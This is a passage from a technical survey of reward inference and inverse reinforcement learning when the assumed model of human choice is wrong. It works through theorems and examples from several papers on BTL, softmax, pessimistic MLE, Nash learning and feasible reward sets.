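Freedman and colleagues simulated this kind of mistake in four gridworlds. A simulated person demonstrated the best path from their own set of options. A robot then updated its beliefs about the reward by Bayes' rule under the softmax model, but assumed a different set. Regret was the true reward that the robot lost by assuming the wrong set. The researchers divided the mistakes into five classes of 24 cases each, according to how the two sets overlapped and whether the person's set contained the best path overall.

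The median regret was zero in every class, so the mistake usually didn't change what the robot did. The mean regret was also small in four classes, at no more than 0.23, but it was 2.06 in the fifth, where one case reached 24.7. In that class, the person's set and the robot's set each contained paths that the other lacked, and only the robot's set contained the best one. When the person's choice was the worst path in the robot's set, the robot inferred roughly the opposite of the true reward.

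They also prove that some mistakes cancel out on average. Suppose the person would choose the same path from either set, and the two sets are equally likely to be swapped. Any loss from one order then equals the gain from the other, so the average regret is zero. This doesn't help an engineer who makes the same mistake every time, because the losses are never offset by the opposite mistake.

In a more realistic test, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, perhaps because "goal" suggests an end point. The robot also considered a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. That one extra path gave the robot a badly wrong belief and a regret of 0.67.

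Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming large choice sets, since the worst class arises only when the person has options that the robot leaves out. This advice doesn't help in the peanut example, because the robot's set already includes everything the shopper saw.

When the shopper overlooks the cheaper pack, the model's error is large by KL divergence, though it may sound slight. If that pack is worth 1 more to her, softmax predicts a 27% chance that she buys the flashy one, but she always buys it. The model error is 1.3, about a hundred times larger than in the number-picking example. It is 4.7 for the earlier driver who misses the exit. The encouraging theorem does not rule out large reward errors in either case.

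### Why the results are compatible

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites both lines of work as evidence that reward inference is highly brittle, although Hong and colleagues drew a mostly optimistic conclusion. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring reward error differently. Two of the earlier two-arm examples show how much these measures can differ.

| True difference | Softmax prediction for the better arm | Actual rate | Fitted difference | Squared error | STARC distance |
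|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50.5% | 49.5% | −0.02 | 0.0016 | 1 |
| 6.91 | 99.9% | 99.99% | 9.21 | 5.3 | 0 |

In the first row, the fitted reward ranks the wrong arm first. This is the worst possible result by STARC, but the person loses only 0.02. In the second row, the squared error is large but the ranking is right. STARC is the better guide to whether a policy will choose well. Squared error matters more when the size of the reward matters, as in RLHF, which balances the reward against a KL penalty.

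The two sides also allow different rewards. Skalse and Abate let every transition have its own reward of any size, and a single bad case is enough to rule out a guarantee. In the investment example, an analyst who assumes 0.95 can add 28.5 to the cost and 30 to the return without changing the likelihood. The likelihood is therefore flat in that direction, so $c$ is zero and the encouraging theorem gives no guarantee. Hong and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that only one reward fits the data best, and their experiments had a single unknown parameter, so hidden investments could not arise.

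Skalse and Abate object that this assumption rarely holds in practice, and that the paper doesn't establish when log-concavity holds. But they accept that their own negative results may disappear when the set of possible rewards is small. For instance, if only one transition can have a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best. This helps only if the analyst knows enough to choose a small set that still contains the true reward.

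The effect of the error also depends on where the reward will be used. Suppose the 0.90 discount factor in the investment example reflects the person's actual preferences rather than short-sightedness. An analyst who uses 0.95 both to infer the reward and to plan in the same environment still chooses the direct route, as the person wants, because the two errors cancel. They may not cancel if the analyst later corrects the discount factor or uses the reward in another environment.

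Neither Hong and colleagues nor Skalse and Abate offer a guarantee for new environments. Hong and colleagues measure distances between parameters partly because a small disagreement between rewards can cause a large loss in some environments. Skalse and Abate prove that the standard models can't guarantee good behaviour under new dynamics or a new discount factor, even when the behavioural model is exactly right. Demonstrations from several environments can help. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 proof that such demonstrations guarantee transfer if the environments' transition matrices are linearly independent, even when the data don't fully determine the reward.

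## Which optimality guarantees survive a wrong choice model?

Most theorems that bound a learned policy's suboptimality assume that the choice model is correct. When it is wrong, how much of the guarantee still holds depends on where the proof uses that assumption.

### The bound for pessimistic MLE

Pessimistic MLE, which picks the policy with the best worst-case reward in a confidence set, comes with a guarantee of this kind. Zhu and colleagues assume that each reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features and that annotators make $n$ comparisons. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

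$$\text{suboptimality}\;\le\;\frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\;\times\;\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}(\phi^*-v)\big\|.$$

The first factor is the width of the confidence set, where $C$ is a fixed constant and $\gamma$ measures the curvature of the log-likelihood. The second factor measures coverage, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the feature differences in the compared pairs, $\phi^*$ is the average feature vector of the best policy, and $v$ is the adjustable reference point. The full theorem adds a term for directions that no comparison covers.

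In the earlier three-arm example, 99 of every 100 comparisons are between arms 1 and 2, and one is between arms 2 and 3. Measured from arm 2, the coverage factor is $1/\sqrt{0.01}=10$ for arm 3 and about 1 for arm 1. A bound for arm 3 as tight as the one for arm 1 therefore takes about 100 times as many comparisons, but it still shrinks to zero as the number of comparisons grows.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the value of pessimism with four arms whose rewards are −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. The same feature explains why arm 1 beats arm 2 and why arm 4 beats arm 3. Annotators compare arms 2 and 3 once, and all their other comparisons are between arms 1 and 2. Under BTL, arm 2 beats arm 3 about 27% of the time. When it does, the ordinary MLE can rank arm 1 or arm 2 first, and either choice gives a reward at least 1 below the best arm's. The MLE's average suboptimality stays above 0.1 for every $n$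 greater than 1.

Arm 4, the best arm, never appears in a comparison, but the data cover it well because the comparisons of arms 1 and 2 measure its lead over arm 3. The suboptimality of pessimistic MLE therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, each repeated 100 times, ordinary MLE kept producing poor policies while pessimistic MLE improved.

### Where the proof uses each premise

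The guarantee assumes that annotators follow BTL, the true parameter lies in a ball of radius $B$, and the data cover the target policy.

Like the encouraging theorem of Hong and colleagues, the proof relies on curvature, which the ball keeps above zero. Because the ball contains the true parameter and the MLE is the best fit within the ball, the MLE fits the data at least as well as the true parameter does. The distance between the MLE and the true parameter is therefore at most a constant times the slope of the log-likelihood at the true parameter, divided by $\gamma$.

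The proof uses BTL to bound that slope. Each comparison contributes its feature difference times the prediction error (the label minus the predicted probability). Under BTL, the label is 1 with the predicted probability, so these contributions have mean zero and the slope shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$. Under any other choice rule, the mean is generally not zero, and more data doesn't remove it.

The last step goes from rewards to policies. If the true reward is in the confidence set, the learned policy's worst-case value is no higher than its true value. Its shortfall from the best policy is then at most the gap between the best policy's true and worst-case values. Data coverage matters only in this step, and only for the target policy, which here is the best one. The same argument works for any other target, so if the data cover a decent policy, the learned policy is nearly as good as that one.

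The guarantee also assumes that the reward is linear. For nonlinear reward functions, such as neural networks, Zhu and colleagues prove a version of the estimation bound with a term that doesn't vanish as $n$ grows. They leave open whether a better proof could remove this term.

### The curvature constant

$\gamma$ is the lowest curvature in the ball, which, as in the earlier two-arm case, occurs at the largest permitted reward difference $D$:

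$$\gamma=\sigma(D)\,\sigma(-D)=\frac{1}{2+e^{D}+e^{-D}}.$$

It falls from 0.105 at $D=2$ to about 0.000045 at $D=10$, which makes the bound about 2,300 times larger.

For feature vectors of length at most $L$, the paper's lemma states $D=LB$, but its proof and a later theorem about rankings use $D=2LB$. The second value is correct, because two feature vectors of length $L$ can be $2L$ apart. In a bandit, the exact value is $\sqrt2\,B$. The earlier figure of 875 times as much data for raising $B$ from 1 to 5 used the lemma's stated value. With $D=\sqrt2\,B$, the figure is about 34,000 times.

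### Adding a term for model error

The same proof shows what remains when BTL is only approximately right. Let $\varepsilon$ be the typical gap (the root mean square over comparisons) between the actual preference rates and the rates that BTL predicts from the true rewards. With unlimited data, the slope at the true parameter has size at most $\varepsilon$, so

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_\Sigma\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma}.$$

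The left side is the typical error in the fitted reward difference of a compared pair. Suppose two arms truly differ by 1, so BTL predicts that the annotator will choose the better one 73.1% of the time, but the annotator chooses it 75% of the time. The fitted difference is then 1.10, an error of 0.10. This estimate is the same whether the analyst permits differences up to 2 or up to 10, but the bound rises from 0.18 to 417, which is too large to be useful.

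An analyst could fix pessimistic MLE by widening the confidence set by $\varepsilon/\gamma$ so that it contains the true reward again, but this requires knowing $\varepsilon$, which depends on the unknown rewards.

No finite rewards make BTL reproduce a greedy evaluator's choices, so she always violates either the BTL premise or the ball premise. Enlarging the ball brings BTL closer to her behaviour but also shrinks $\gamma$.

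The three-arm example shows which effect is stronger. The table applies the bound above to the 99-to-1 data. The target is the evenly spaced rewards on the edge of the ball, which rank the arms correctly.

| $B$ | Target for $r_3-r_2$ | $\varepsilon$ | $\gamma$ | Bound on the error in $r_3-r_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.157 | 21 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 0.107 | 0.0140 | 77 |
| 5 | 3.54 | 0.028 | 0.00085 | 334 |

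The theorem can prove that arm 3 ranks above arm 2 only if the error bound is smaller than the target. The bound is far larger in every row, and the gap widens as $B$ grows. At $B=5$ the bounded MLE does rank arm 3 first, but the theorem can't prove that it will.

### What fast rates for IRL bound

Zhu and colleagues extend their guarantee to IRL under a similar assumption, that experts choose whole trajectories by softmax. The bound grows in proportion to the number of possible trajectories, which is almost ten million for ten steps with five possible actions at each step.

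*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) avoids that factor and drops the assumption that the expert follows softmax. It studies min-max IRL, where the goal is to find the reward under which the expert falls least short of the best softmax policy. In a deterministic environment, this is the same as maximum-likelihood IRL. With random transitions, the two methods agree given unlimited data but can differ on a finite sample. In the finite-sample case, the min-max problem is still convex, but the likelihood is not generally concave.

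For rewards that are weighted sums of features, and once the number of expert trajectories $n$ is large enough, they prove that

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta_\star\|_H^2\;\lesssim\;\frac{d_\star\log(1/\delta)}{n},$$

leaving out a term that shrinks like $1/n^2$. The symbol $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor, and $H$ is the curvature of the loss at $\theta_\star$. The effective dimension $d_\star$ compares how much the expert's feature totals vary with that curvature. Earlier IRL guarantees for the excess loss shrank only like $1/\sqrt n$.

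Here $\theta_\star$ is the pseudo-true reward, the parameter within the ball that fits the expert best. The theorem doesn't bound the distance between $\theta_\star$ and the expert's actual reward. In the matching result for behaviour, the KL divergence from the expert's trajectories to the learned policy's approaches the smallest value that any permitted reward achieves, which isn't zero if the model is wrong.

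The theorem applies to the earlier example of the driver who misses the exit. The pseudo-true reward there ranks the 30-minute detour first, so the fast rate makes the analyst certain of the wrong answer sooner. The smallest achievable KL divergence is 2.03. The fitted reward has the wrong sign in about 55% of data sets after 1,000 trips and in practically all of them after a million.

In an even simpler case, the expert always picks arm 1 of two arms. Every data set then gives the same estimate, which is the largest reward difference that the ball allows. The estimation error is therefore zero, even though the estimate reflects only the analyst's choice of ball.

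For the maximum-likelihood version, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also derive a bound on the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how much two distributions differ and never exceeds 2. One term in the bound contains the logarithm of the largest ratio between the expert's probability of a trajectory and the best-fitting model's. That ratio can be infinite even when the KL divergence is finite, for example if the density of an expert's steering angles grows without limit near one value. For the driver the ratio is modest, but another term is four times the KL divergence, or about 8, so the bound is above the maximum possible distance and therefore uninformative.

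### A guarantee for the policy but not the reward

One result in the same paper needs no assumption about how the expert chooses. If the true reward is one of the permitted rewards, the learned policy earns almost as much true reward as the expert:

$$\text{expert's reward}-\text{policy's reward}\;\le\;\beta\,\Delta_H+2\Delta_n.$$

$\Delta_n$ is the sampling error in the expert's average features, scaled by the size of the permitted rewards. $\Delta_H$ is the largest difference in entropy between two policies, and $\beta$ is the weight on entropy. Reducing $\beta$ as demonstrations accumulate removes the first term in the limit. The unregularised version of this result is older. It holds because a policy that matches the expert's average features also matches the expert on any weighted sum of them.

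The driver and the fitted softmax policy have the same average delay, 3.6 minutes, so they are equally good under the true reward, even though the fitted reward has the wrong sign. But a planner that maximises the fitted reward will choose the detour every time, with a delay of 30 minutes. The guarantee covers the policy produced during fitting, not a policy that someone later optimises against the fitted reward. It also guarantees only that the fitted policy does as well as the driver, whose average delay is well above the best route's.

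### Rewards for use in other environments

People often want the reward itself because they plan to use it elsewhere. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that can choose where to watch the expert, such as a laboratory that varies the friction or mass of the objects a person handles. The algorithm first requests demonstrations in each environment in turn, then repeatedly picks the environment that would add the most information relative to what the learner already has.

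The method's worst suboptimality across the available environments provably shrinks roughly like $1/n$ in the number of rounds, however many environments there are. The same rate holds in new environments, apart from an error from parts of the reward that no available environment reveals. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

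The main theorem assumes that the true parameter lies in a known ball and that the expert chooses by softmax with a known noise scale. The softmax assumption excludes deterministic experts. The bound on the length of the first phase is inversely proportional to the curvature in the least informative direction, and this curvature falls to zero as experts become deterministic.

Villin and colleagues extend their results to misspecified experts by adding an error proportional to the expert's suboptimality. They measure suboptimality with a bonus for entropy, so a perfectly consistent expert can fall short too. Two cases with two arms, both assuming $\tau=1$, show how much this matters:

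- The arms differ by 1 and the expert's true noise scale is 0.5. The expert picks the better arm 88% of the time and falls short by 0.07, which is small compared with the difference between the arms.
- The arms are worth 0.6 and 0.5 and the person always picks the better one. She falls short by 0.64, more than six times the difference between the arms.

An error proportional to the shortfall may be acceptable in the first case. In the second it could easily hide which arm is better.

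### Correct demonstrations and a wrong answer

In the driver example, maximum likelihood fails because the expert makes mistakes. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can fail even when every demonstration is correct. The motivating case is training chatbots on expert answers, where a question may have a huge number of correct answers and the learner needs to give only one.

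In the paper's first example, every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and there are two candidate rules for marking them. Under the strict rule only 0 is correct, and under the lenient rule both are. The strict rule is the true one, so every demonstration is 0, which is consistent with both rules.

Suppose the analyst allows any policy that gives only answers accepted by one of the rules. A maximum-likelihood policy must copy the demonstrations on questions it has seen. On a new question, it may answer 1, because the lenient rule allows that and the new question doesn't affect the likelihood. If nearly all test questions are new, its accuracy can be close to zero.

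A smaller policy class doesn't solve the problem. The analyst might assume that experts choose uniformly among the correct answers, which is what softmax predicts as the noise shrinks to zero. Joshi and colleagues prove that the MLE can then be unique and still almost always wrong. A case with 20 possible answers to a single question shows how:

| | Answers it accepts | Probability of answer 1 if experts choose uniformly |
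|---|---|---|
| True rule | 1 and 11 to 20 | 1/11 |
| False rule | 1 to 10 | 1/10 |

The expert always gives answer 1, which is correct. The false rule makes that answer more probable because it accepts fewer alternatives, so maximum likelihood selects the false rule after any number of demonstrations. The resulting policy picks uniformly from answers 1 to 10 and is right 10% of the time. With more answers, the accuracy can be arbitrarily low.

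The expert in this example is optimal, and the true rule is one of only two candidates. The only error is the assumption about how the expert picks among equally good answers. Maximum likelihood has a good guarantee if the expert's policy belongs to a small known class, but that requires knowing a lot about the expert's habits.

Joshi and colleagues propose an algorithm that assumes only that the true rule is on a finite list. It gives each candidate rule a weight of 1, and then for each question it:

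1. gives the answer whose supporting rules have the greatest total weight;
2. looks at the expert's answer and deletes every rule that rejects it;
3. doubles the weight of every remaining rule that rejects the algorithm's own answer.

The algorithm gets no feedback on whether its own answer was right, but the total weight of the rules never increases, because the rules supporting its answer weighed at least as much as those supporting the expert's. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true rule, so with $N$ rules and $M$ mistakes, $2^M\le N$. With a million rules, the algorithm therefore makes at most 19 mistakes, while a plain majority vote among the surviving rules can make almost 500,000.

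In the 20-answer example, both rules accept answer 1, so the algorithm gives that answer and is always right. A more general version handles graded rewards and imperfect experts, and is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the expert.

The guarantee is hard to use at the scale of a neural network. If a reward model has a billion parameters of 32 bits each, the bound allows up to 32 billion mistakes, and the algorithm as written would have to store a weight for every possible setting of those parameters. The algorithm also returns a policy rather than a reward.

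### Comparisons from people who differ

With comparison data, BTL can be right for each person and wrong for the group. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how much this costs. Each user values every option between 0 and 1 and prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u_x-u_y))$, where $u_x$ and $u_y$ are the user's values and a larger $\kappa$ means more consistent choices. With unlimited comparisons, a method's distortion is the largest value, over all possible populations, of

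$$\frac{\text{best achievable average reward}}{\text{average reward of the learned policy}}.$$

No method can achieve a perfect distortion of 1 if each user makes only one comparison. Suppose $\kappa=10$, and 4.8% of users value option A at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 95.2% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The minority almost always picks A, and the majority slightly prefers the other options. These effects cancel, so every comparison splits 50–50 and no method can tell A from the rest. Yet A's average value is 0.048, five times that of any other option.

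Nash learning from human feedback does as well as this limit allows. It drops the reward model and looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats more than half the time. Its guarantee follows from a property of the logistic function. For values between 0 and 1,

$$\sigma(\kappa(u_x-u_y))-\tfrac12\;\le\;\tfrac{\kappa}{4}\,u_x-\big(\sigma(\kappa)-\tfrac12\big)u_y.$$

Let $x$ come from the Nash policy and $y$ from the policy with the highest average reward. The left side then averages at least zero. Averaging the right side over users and options gives

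$$\frac{\text{best average reward}}{\text{Nash policy's average reward}}\;\le\;\frac{\kappa/4}{\sigma(\kappa)-\tfrac12}.$$

Without a limit on how far the policy can move from the reference policy, RLHF selects the option with the highest average win rate. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion in this case is at most the square of the Nash bound.

| $\kappa$ | How often a user picks an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF |
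|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

For large $\kappa$, RLHF's distortion is at least about $\kappa$, roughly twice that of Nash learning.

Adding a limit on the KL divergence from the reference policy leaves the Nash bound unchanged, but RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with $\kappa$. The proof uses three responses. In a version with $\kappa=10$, one user in 1,000 values b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Everyone else values a at 0.1, b at 0 and c at 1. Nearly all comparisons involve c, which almost always wins. But b beats c about 0.10% of the time, because of the few users who value b, and a beats c only 0.06% of the time. If c appears more than about 1,100 times as often as a or b, RLHF gives b a higher reward than a, although users value a 100 times as much on average.

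This error does no harm if the policy can choose c. But suppose the reference policy almost never produces c and splits its probability between a and b. Under a KL limit of log 2, the policy can move all its probability to b but can hardly raise the probability of c, so RLHF produces b almost every time. Nash learning would favour a, which beats b in 73% of direct comparisons.

The example requires comparisons drawn from a very different distribution than the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two distributions match, as they would if engineers compared only responses from the reference policy. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper bound, even for a fixed $\kappa$. They warn that this could affect public chatbot leaderboards, which use the same MLE and deliberately show new and highly ranked models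 more often.

All of these upper bounds grow with $\kappa$, so none of them covers a population of greedy users, whose comparisons don't show how strongly they prefer one option to the other. Gölz and colleagues note that voting theorists have long studied this setting and found that the Borda count has infinite distortion in it.

### Premises and what remains without them

| Guarantee | Premise about choice | What remains if the premise fails |
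|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic MLE gives a near-optimal policy (Zhu and colleagues) | BTL, with the true parameter in a ball | An error of up to $\varepsilon/\gamma$ in fitted reward differences, however much data there is |
| IRL converges quickly to the best-fitting reward (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour) | None, but the best fit is the true reward only if experts follow softmax | Fast convergence to a reward that may rank actions wrongly |
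| The policy fitted by IRL does nearly as well as the expert (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour) | None, but the true reward must be in the permitted class | Holds under any choice rule, but not for policies optimised later against the reward |
| The learned reward works across environments (Villin and colleagues) | Softmax with a known noise scale | An added error proportional to the expert's shortfall |
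| Maximum likelihood gives correct answers (Joshi and colleagues) | The expert's policy is in a small known class | Accuracy can be close to zero even if every demonstration is correct |
| Reweighting rules gives correct answers (Joshi and colleagues) | None, but the true rule must be on a finite list | Holds for any way of choosing among correct answers |
| Nash learning achieves a fixed share of the best average reward (Gölz and colleagues) | Each user follows BTL, though users may differ | The guaranteed share falls towards zero as users become greedy |

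## What can be learned without assuming a choice model?

Without a choice model, an analyst can still look for the reward functions under which a person's choices are optimal or nearly so, though not for the one that makes those choices most probable. The set of all such functions is called the feasible reward set. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described such a set in 2000, in one of the founding papers on inverse reinforcement learning.

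Suppose an expert picks arm A 75% of the time and arm B 25%, and let $d = r_A - r_B$. If A is better, she loses $0.25d$ on average by sometimes picking B. If B is better, she loses $0.75|d|$ on average by picking A. An analyst who allows an average loss of at most 0.1 gets the set $-0.13 \le d \le 0.4$, whereas fitting a softmax model gives the single estimate $d = 1.10$. The analyst needs no formula for how mistakes depend on rewards, but does have to assume that the expert's average loss is small.

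### A linear program for demonstrations

Kim and colleagues compute such a set for MDPs. They describe behaviour by its occupancy measure $d(s,a)$, the share of discounted time that a policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. The shares add up to 1, and a policy's average reward is $\sum r(s,a)\,d(s,a)$, which is linear in $d$. Finding the best policy is therefore a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. The constraints are that no share is negative and that the time spent in each state matches the flow into it:

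$$\sum_a d(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\mu_0(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a} P(s'\mid s,a)\,d(s,a),$$

where $\mu_0$ gives the starting probabilities and $P$ the transition probabilities.

Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual assigns each state a value $v(s)$ that is at least as high as any action there can justify:

$$v(s) \ge r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s') \quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

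The smallest possible $(1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu_0(s)v(s)$ equals the best achievable average reward. An expert with occupancy measure $d_e$ is therefore optimal exactly when some $v$ satisfies these inequalities and

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu_0(s)v(s) - \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,d_e(s,a) = 0.$$

All these conditions are linear in $r$ and $v$ together, so the rewards that satisfy them form a region with flat sides that a computer can search efficiently.

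In practice, the analyst has to estimate $d_e$ and the transitions from $N$ recorded trajectories, so Kim and colleagues add two slack terms. The first, $\epsilon_x$, loosens the flow constraints so that sampling errors don't exclude real policies. The second, $\epsilon_g$, lets the quantity in the last equation differ slightly from zero, so the expert only has to be nearly optimal. State-action pairs that never appear in the data get a reward of zero.

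### Picking one reward

The set always contains the zero reward, under which every policy is optimal. If $\epsilon_g$ is positive, the set also contains a scaled-down copy of every reward function, including one that ranks all policies backwards. This is because multiplying a reward by a small positive constant multiplies the expert's loss by the same constant.

The analyst therefore needs a rule for choosing one reward. Kim and colleagues choose the one that maximises the difference between the expert's average reward and that of a poor policy, such as picking actions uniformly at random. In the two-arm example, this selects $d = 0.4$, the upper end of the range. Doubling the permitted loss would double $d$, so the size of the fitted difference reflects how much loss the analyst permits, not how strong the expert's preference is.

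The method can also fail where softmax did. The earlier driver takes the fastest of eleven routes 88% of the time and a 30-minute detour the other 12%. With unlimited data and no slack ($\epsilon_g = 0$), every route the driver uses must be among the best, so the linear program gives the fastest route and the detour a reward of 1 each, and the nine one-minute routes 0. The method fails here because it wrongly assumes that the driver is optimal, even though it uses no choice model.

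### The guarantee for demonstrations

Theorem 3.3 in the paper states that, with probability at least $1-3\delta$, the expert's average reward is within $\epsilon$ of any rival policy's under the chosen reward. For trajectories of length $H$,

$$\epsilon = \epsilon_g + (1+B)\gamma^H + (1-\gamma^H)\left(\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\log\frac1\delta} + B\sqrt{\frac{2|S||A|}{N}\log\frac2\delta}\right),$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The constant $B$ limits how many times more often a rival may visit a state-action pair than the expert does.

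The guarantee is about the learned reward, so it doesn't bound suboptimality under the true reward. For example, the zero reward satisfies the guarantee perfectly, but a planner that maximises the zero reward may do anything.

The bound can also be loose. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, $B=100$, $\gamma=0.95$ and $H=20$, so the second term alone is about 36, although two policies' average rewards can differ by at most 2. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take trajectories of 135 steps. Reducing the last term to 0.1 as well, for 10 states, 2 actions and $\delta=0.1$, would take about 120 million trajectories.

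Rival policies must also stay within the state-action pairs that the expert visits, a condition the printed theorem omits. If an expert always takes arm 1 of two, arm 2 gets a reward of zero by default. When $\epsilon_g$ is large enough relative to $\epsilon_x$, the set includes a reward of −1 for arm 1, which makes arm 2 look better. Maximising the difference from a random policy avoids this particular mistake, because it gives arm 1 a positive reward.

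### One inequality for each comparison

For comparisons, the method is simpler. Each recorded preference becomes one constraint,

$$r(\text{loser}) - r(\text{winner}) \le \epsilon_r,$$

with all rewards between −1 and 1. A negative $\epsilon_r$ requires every winner to lead by a margin.

This solves the three-arm problem in which the bounded MLE ranked the wrong arm first. With $\epsilon_r=-0.01$, the greedy evaluator's choices give the constraints $r_2\ge r_1+0.01$ and $r_3\ge r_2+0.01$. Every solution ranks arm 3 first, however much more often she compared arms 1 and 2 than arms 2 and 3. The paper also allows $\epsilon_r=0$ here, but that would admit ties.

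The set can also show what the data leave open. In an earlier example, a greedy annotator compared arm 1 with arm 4, arm 2 with arm 3, and arm 3 with arm 4, and the MLE ranked arm 2 above arm 1, even though arm 1 was the best. At a margin of 0.01, minimizing and maximizing $r_1-r_2$ with the linear program gives a range from −1.99 to 1.98, which shows that the comparisons don't determine which of the two arms is better.

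Theorem 4.1 concerns comparisons that the method hasn't seen. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of new comparisons that violate the constraint is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac1\delta}$$

after $n$ comparisons. For $n=1{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$ this is 3.9%. The printed version also counts cases where the two sides of the constraint are equal. That can't be right, because the zero reward with zero slack produces equality every time.

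The proof has a more serious gap. It treats the reward as fixed before the data arrive, but the method chooses the reward to fit the data. With a million responses and 1,000 comparisons, most responses never appear, and the set contains rewards that rank nearly all unseen pairs backwards. A valid bound would need an additional term for how many different rankings the reward class can produce.

Even a valid version would count wrong predictions without measuring how much harm they do. Suppose, as before, that 1% of comparisons are between arms 2 and 3. A sample of 100 comparisons has a 37% chance of not including that pair, in which case the set includes rewards that put arm 2 above arm 3. Such a reward violates only 1% of new comparisons, but maximizing it selects the wrong arm.

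### Contradictory labels

The linear program works poorly when an annotator labels the same pair both ways. A required margin $m>0$ gives $r_A-r_B\ge m$ and $r_B-r_A\ge m$, which cannot both hold. With a slack $\epsilon_r\ge 0$ instead of a margin, the two constraints require only that the rewards differ by at most $\epsilon_r$. These constraints are the same whether the labels split 99–1 or 50–50, and the zero reward always satisfies them.

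The three earlier data patterns, with four comparisons of each pair, show how this relates to maximum likelihood.

| Wins for 1 v 2, 1 v 3 and 2 v 3 | BTL estimate | Linear program with a small margin | Linear program with zero slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–0, 4–0, 4–0 | Infinite | $r_1>r_2>r_3$ | $r_1\ge r_2\ge r_3$ |
| 3–1, 4–0, 4–0 | Partly infinite | No solution | $r_1=r_2\ge r_3$ |
| 3–1, 4–0, 3–1 | Finite | No solution | All equal |

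A linear program with a small enough margin has a solution exactly when the data are completely separated, whereas a finite MLE exists only when they aren't separated at all. The linear program therefore suits consistent labels, while BTL suits noisy ones. An annotator who follows BTL will eventually contradict herself on any pair she compares repeatedly, and the program then has no solution.

An analyst could give each comparison its own slack and minimise the total slack, which is the hinge loss. This problem always has a solution. But contradictory labels then count in proportion to how often they occur, so the answer again depends on how the comparisons were sampled. In the example where A beats B and C 51% of the time and B beats C 99% of the time, A and B tie if each pair is compared equally often.

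### The experiments

Kim and colleagues tested their method on random MDPs with 10 states and 2 actions, with 200 runs per sample size. One action always earned 1.0 and the other 0.9. They measured the total difference between the occupancy measures of the best policy under the learned reward and the best policy under the true reward.

The expert in the demonstration tests took the better action only 52% of the time. The linear program generally had lower error than maximum-likelihood IRL, and a tighter $\epsilon_g$ lowered its error. Adding comparisons reduced the error further, especially when annotators also graded how much better one trajectory was. The simulated annotators never graded the worse trajectory as better, so their grades were unusually informative.

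In the comparison tests, the linear program's error fell quickly with more data, while pessimistic MLE's fell more slowly. According to the main text and one passage in the appendix, both methods received labels from a greedy evaluator, but another passage in the appendix states that discrete labels followed BTL.

The greedy version is more plausible. Under BTL, rewards this close would make the better trajectory win only about 54% of the time. If labels are nearly random, a linear program with 20 unknown rewards and a required margin usually has no solution once there are more than about 40 comparisons. The experiment therefore supports the linear program for consistent annotators but doesn't test it on noisy ones.

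### Several imperfect demonstrators

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* extends the approach to data from several people, none of them optimal. The analyst specifies a limit on each person's loss, computes a feasible set of rewards for each person, and keeps only the rewards that are in every set.

This can correct the failure in the driver example. Suppose rewards run from 0 for the detour to 1 for no delay, so the first driver's true loss is 0.12. A second driver takes the fastest route 90% of the time and one of the one-minute routes the other 10%, and the declared limits on the two drivers' losses are 0.12 and 0.01. Within those limits, the reward that maximises the drivers' average lead over a random policy assigns 1 to the fastest route, 0.9 to the second driver's one-minute route and 0 to the detour. It also assigns 0 to the remaining one-minute routes,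 because neither driver uses them.

The result depends heavily on the declared limits. If the analyst allowed the first driver a loss of only 0.05, the detour's reward would have to be at least 0.58, and the set would no longer contain the true reward. When the limits are unknown, the paper recommends starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on held-out data.

If the limits are correct, each new demonstrator shrinks the set or leaves it unchanged. The paper proves that optimal behaviour is nearly optimal for every remaining reward under either of two conditions. The first is that some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour and the declared limits are small. The second allows every demonstrator to be far from optimal, but requires each seriously wrong reward to be excluded by at least one demonstrator's limit. The paper also constructs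 data for which the first condition gives an arbitrarily tight bound, while a maximum-entropy fit and a BTL fit to ranked demonstrations both have errors above a fixed constant.

One experiment used 20 by 20 grids with 20 hidden shortcuts, and each demonstrator knew a different one. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the truly optimal policy's shortfall under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum-entropy IRL, the shortfall barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. A constant reward would get the best possible score, zero, so the result shows only that the learned reward doesn't penalise optimal behaviour.

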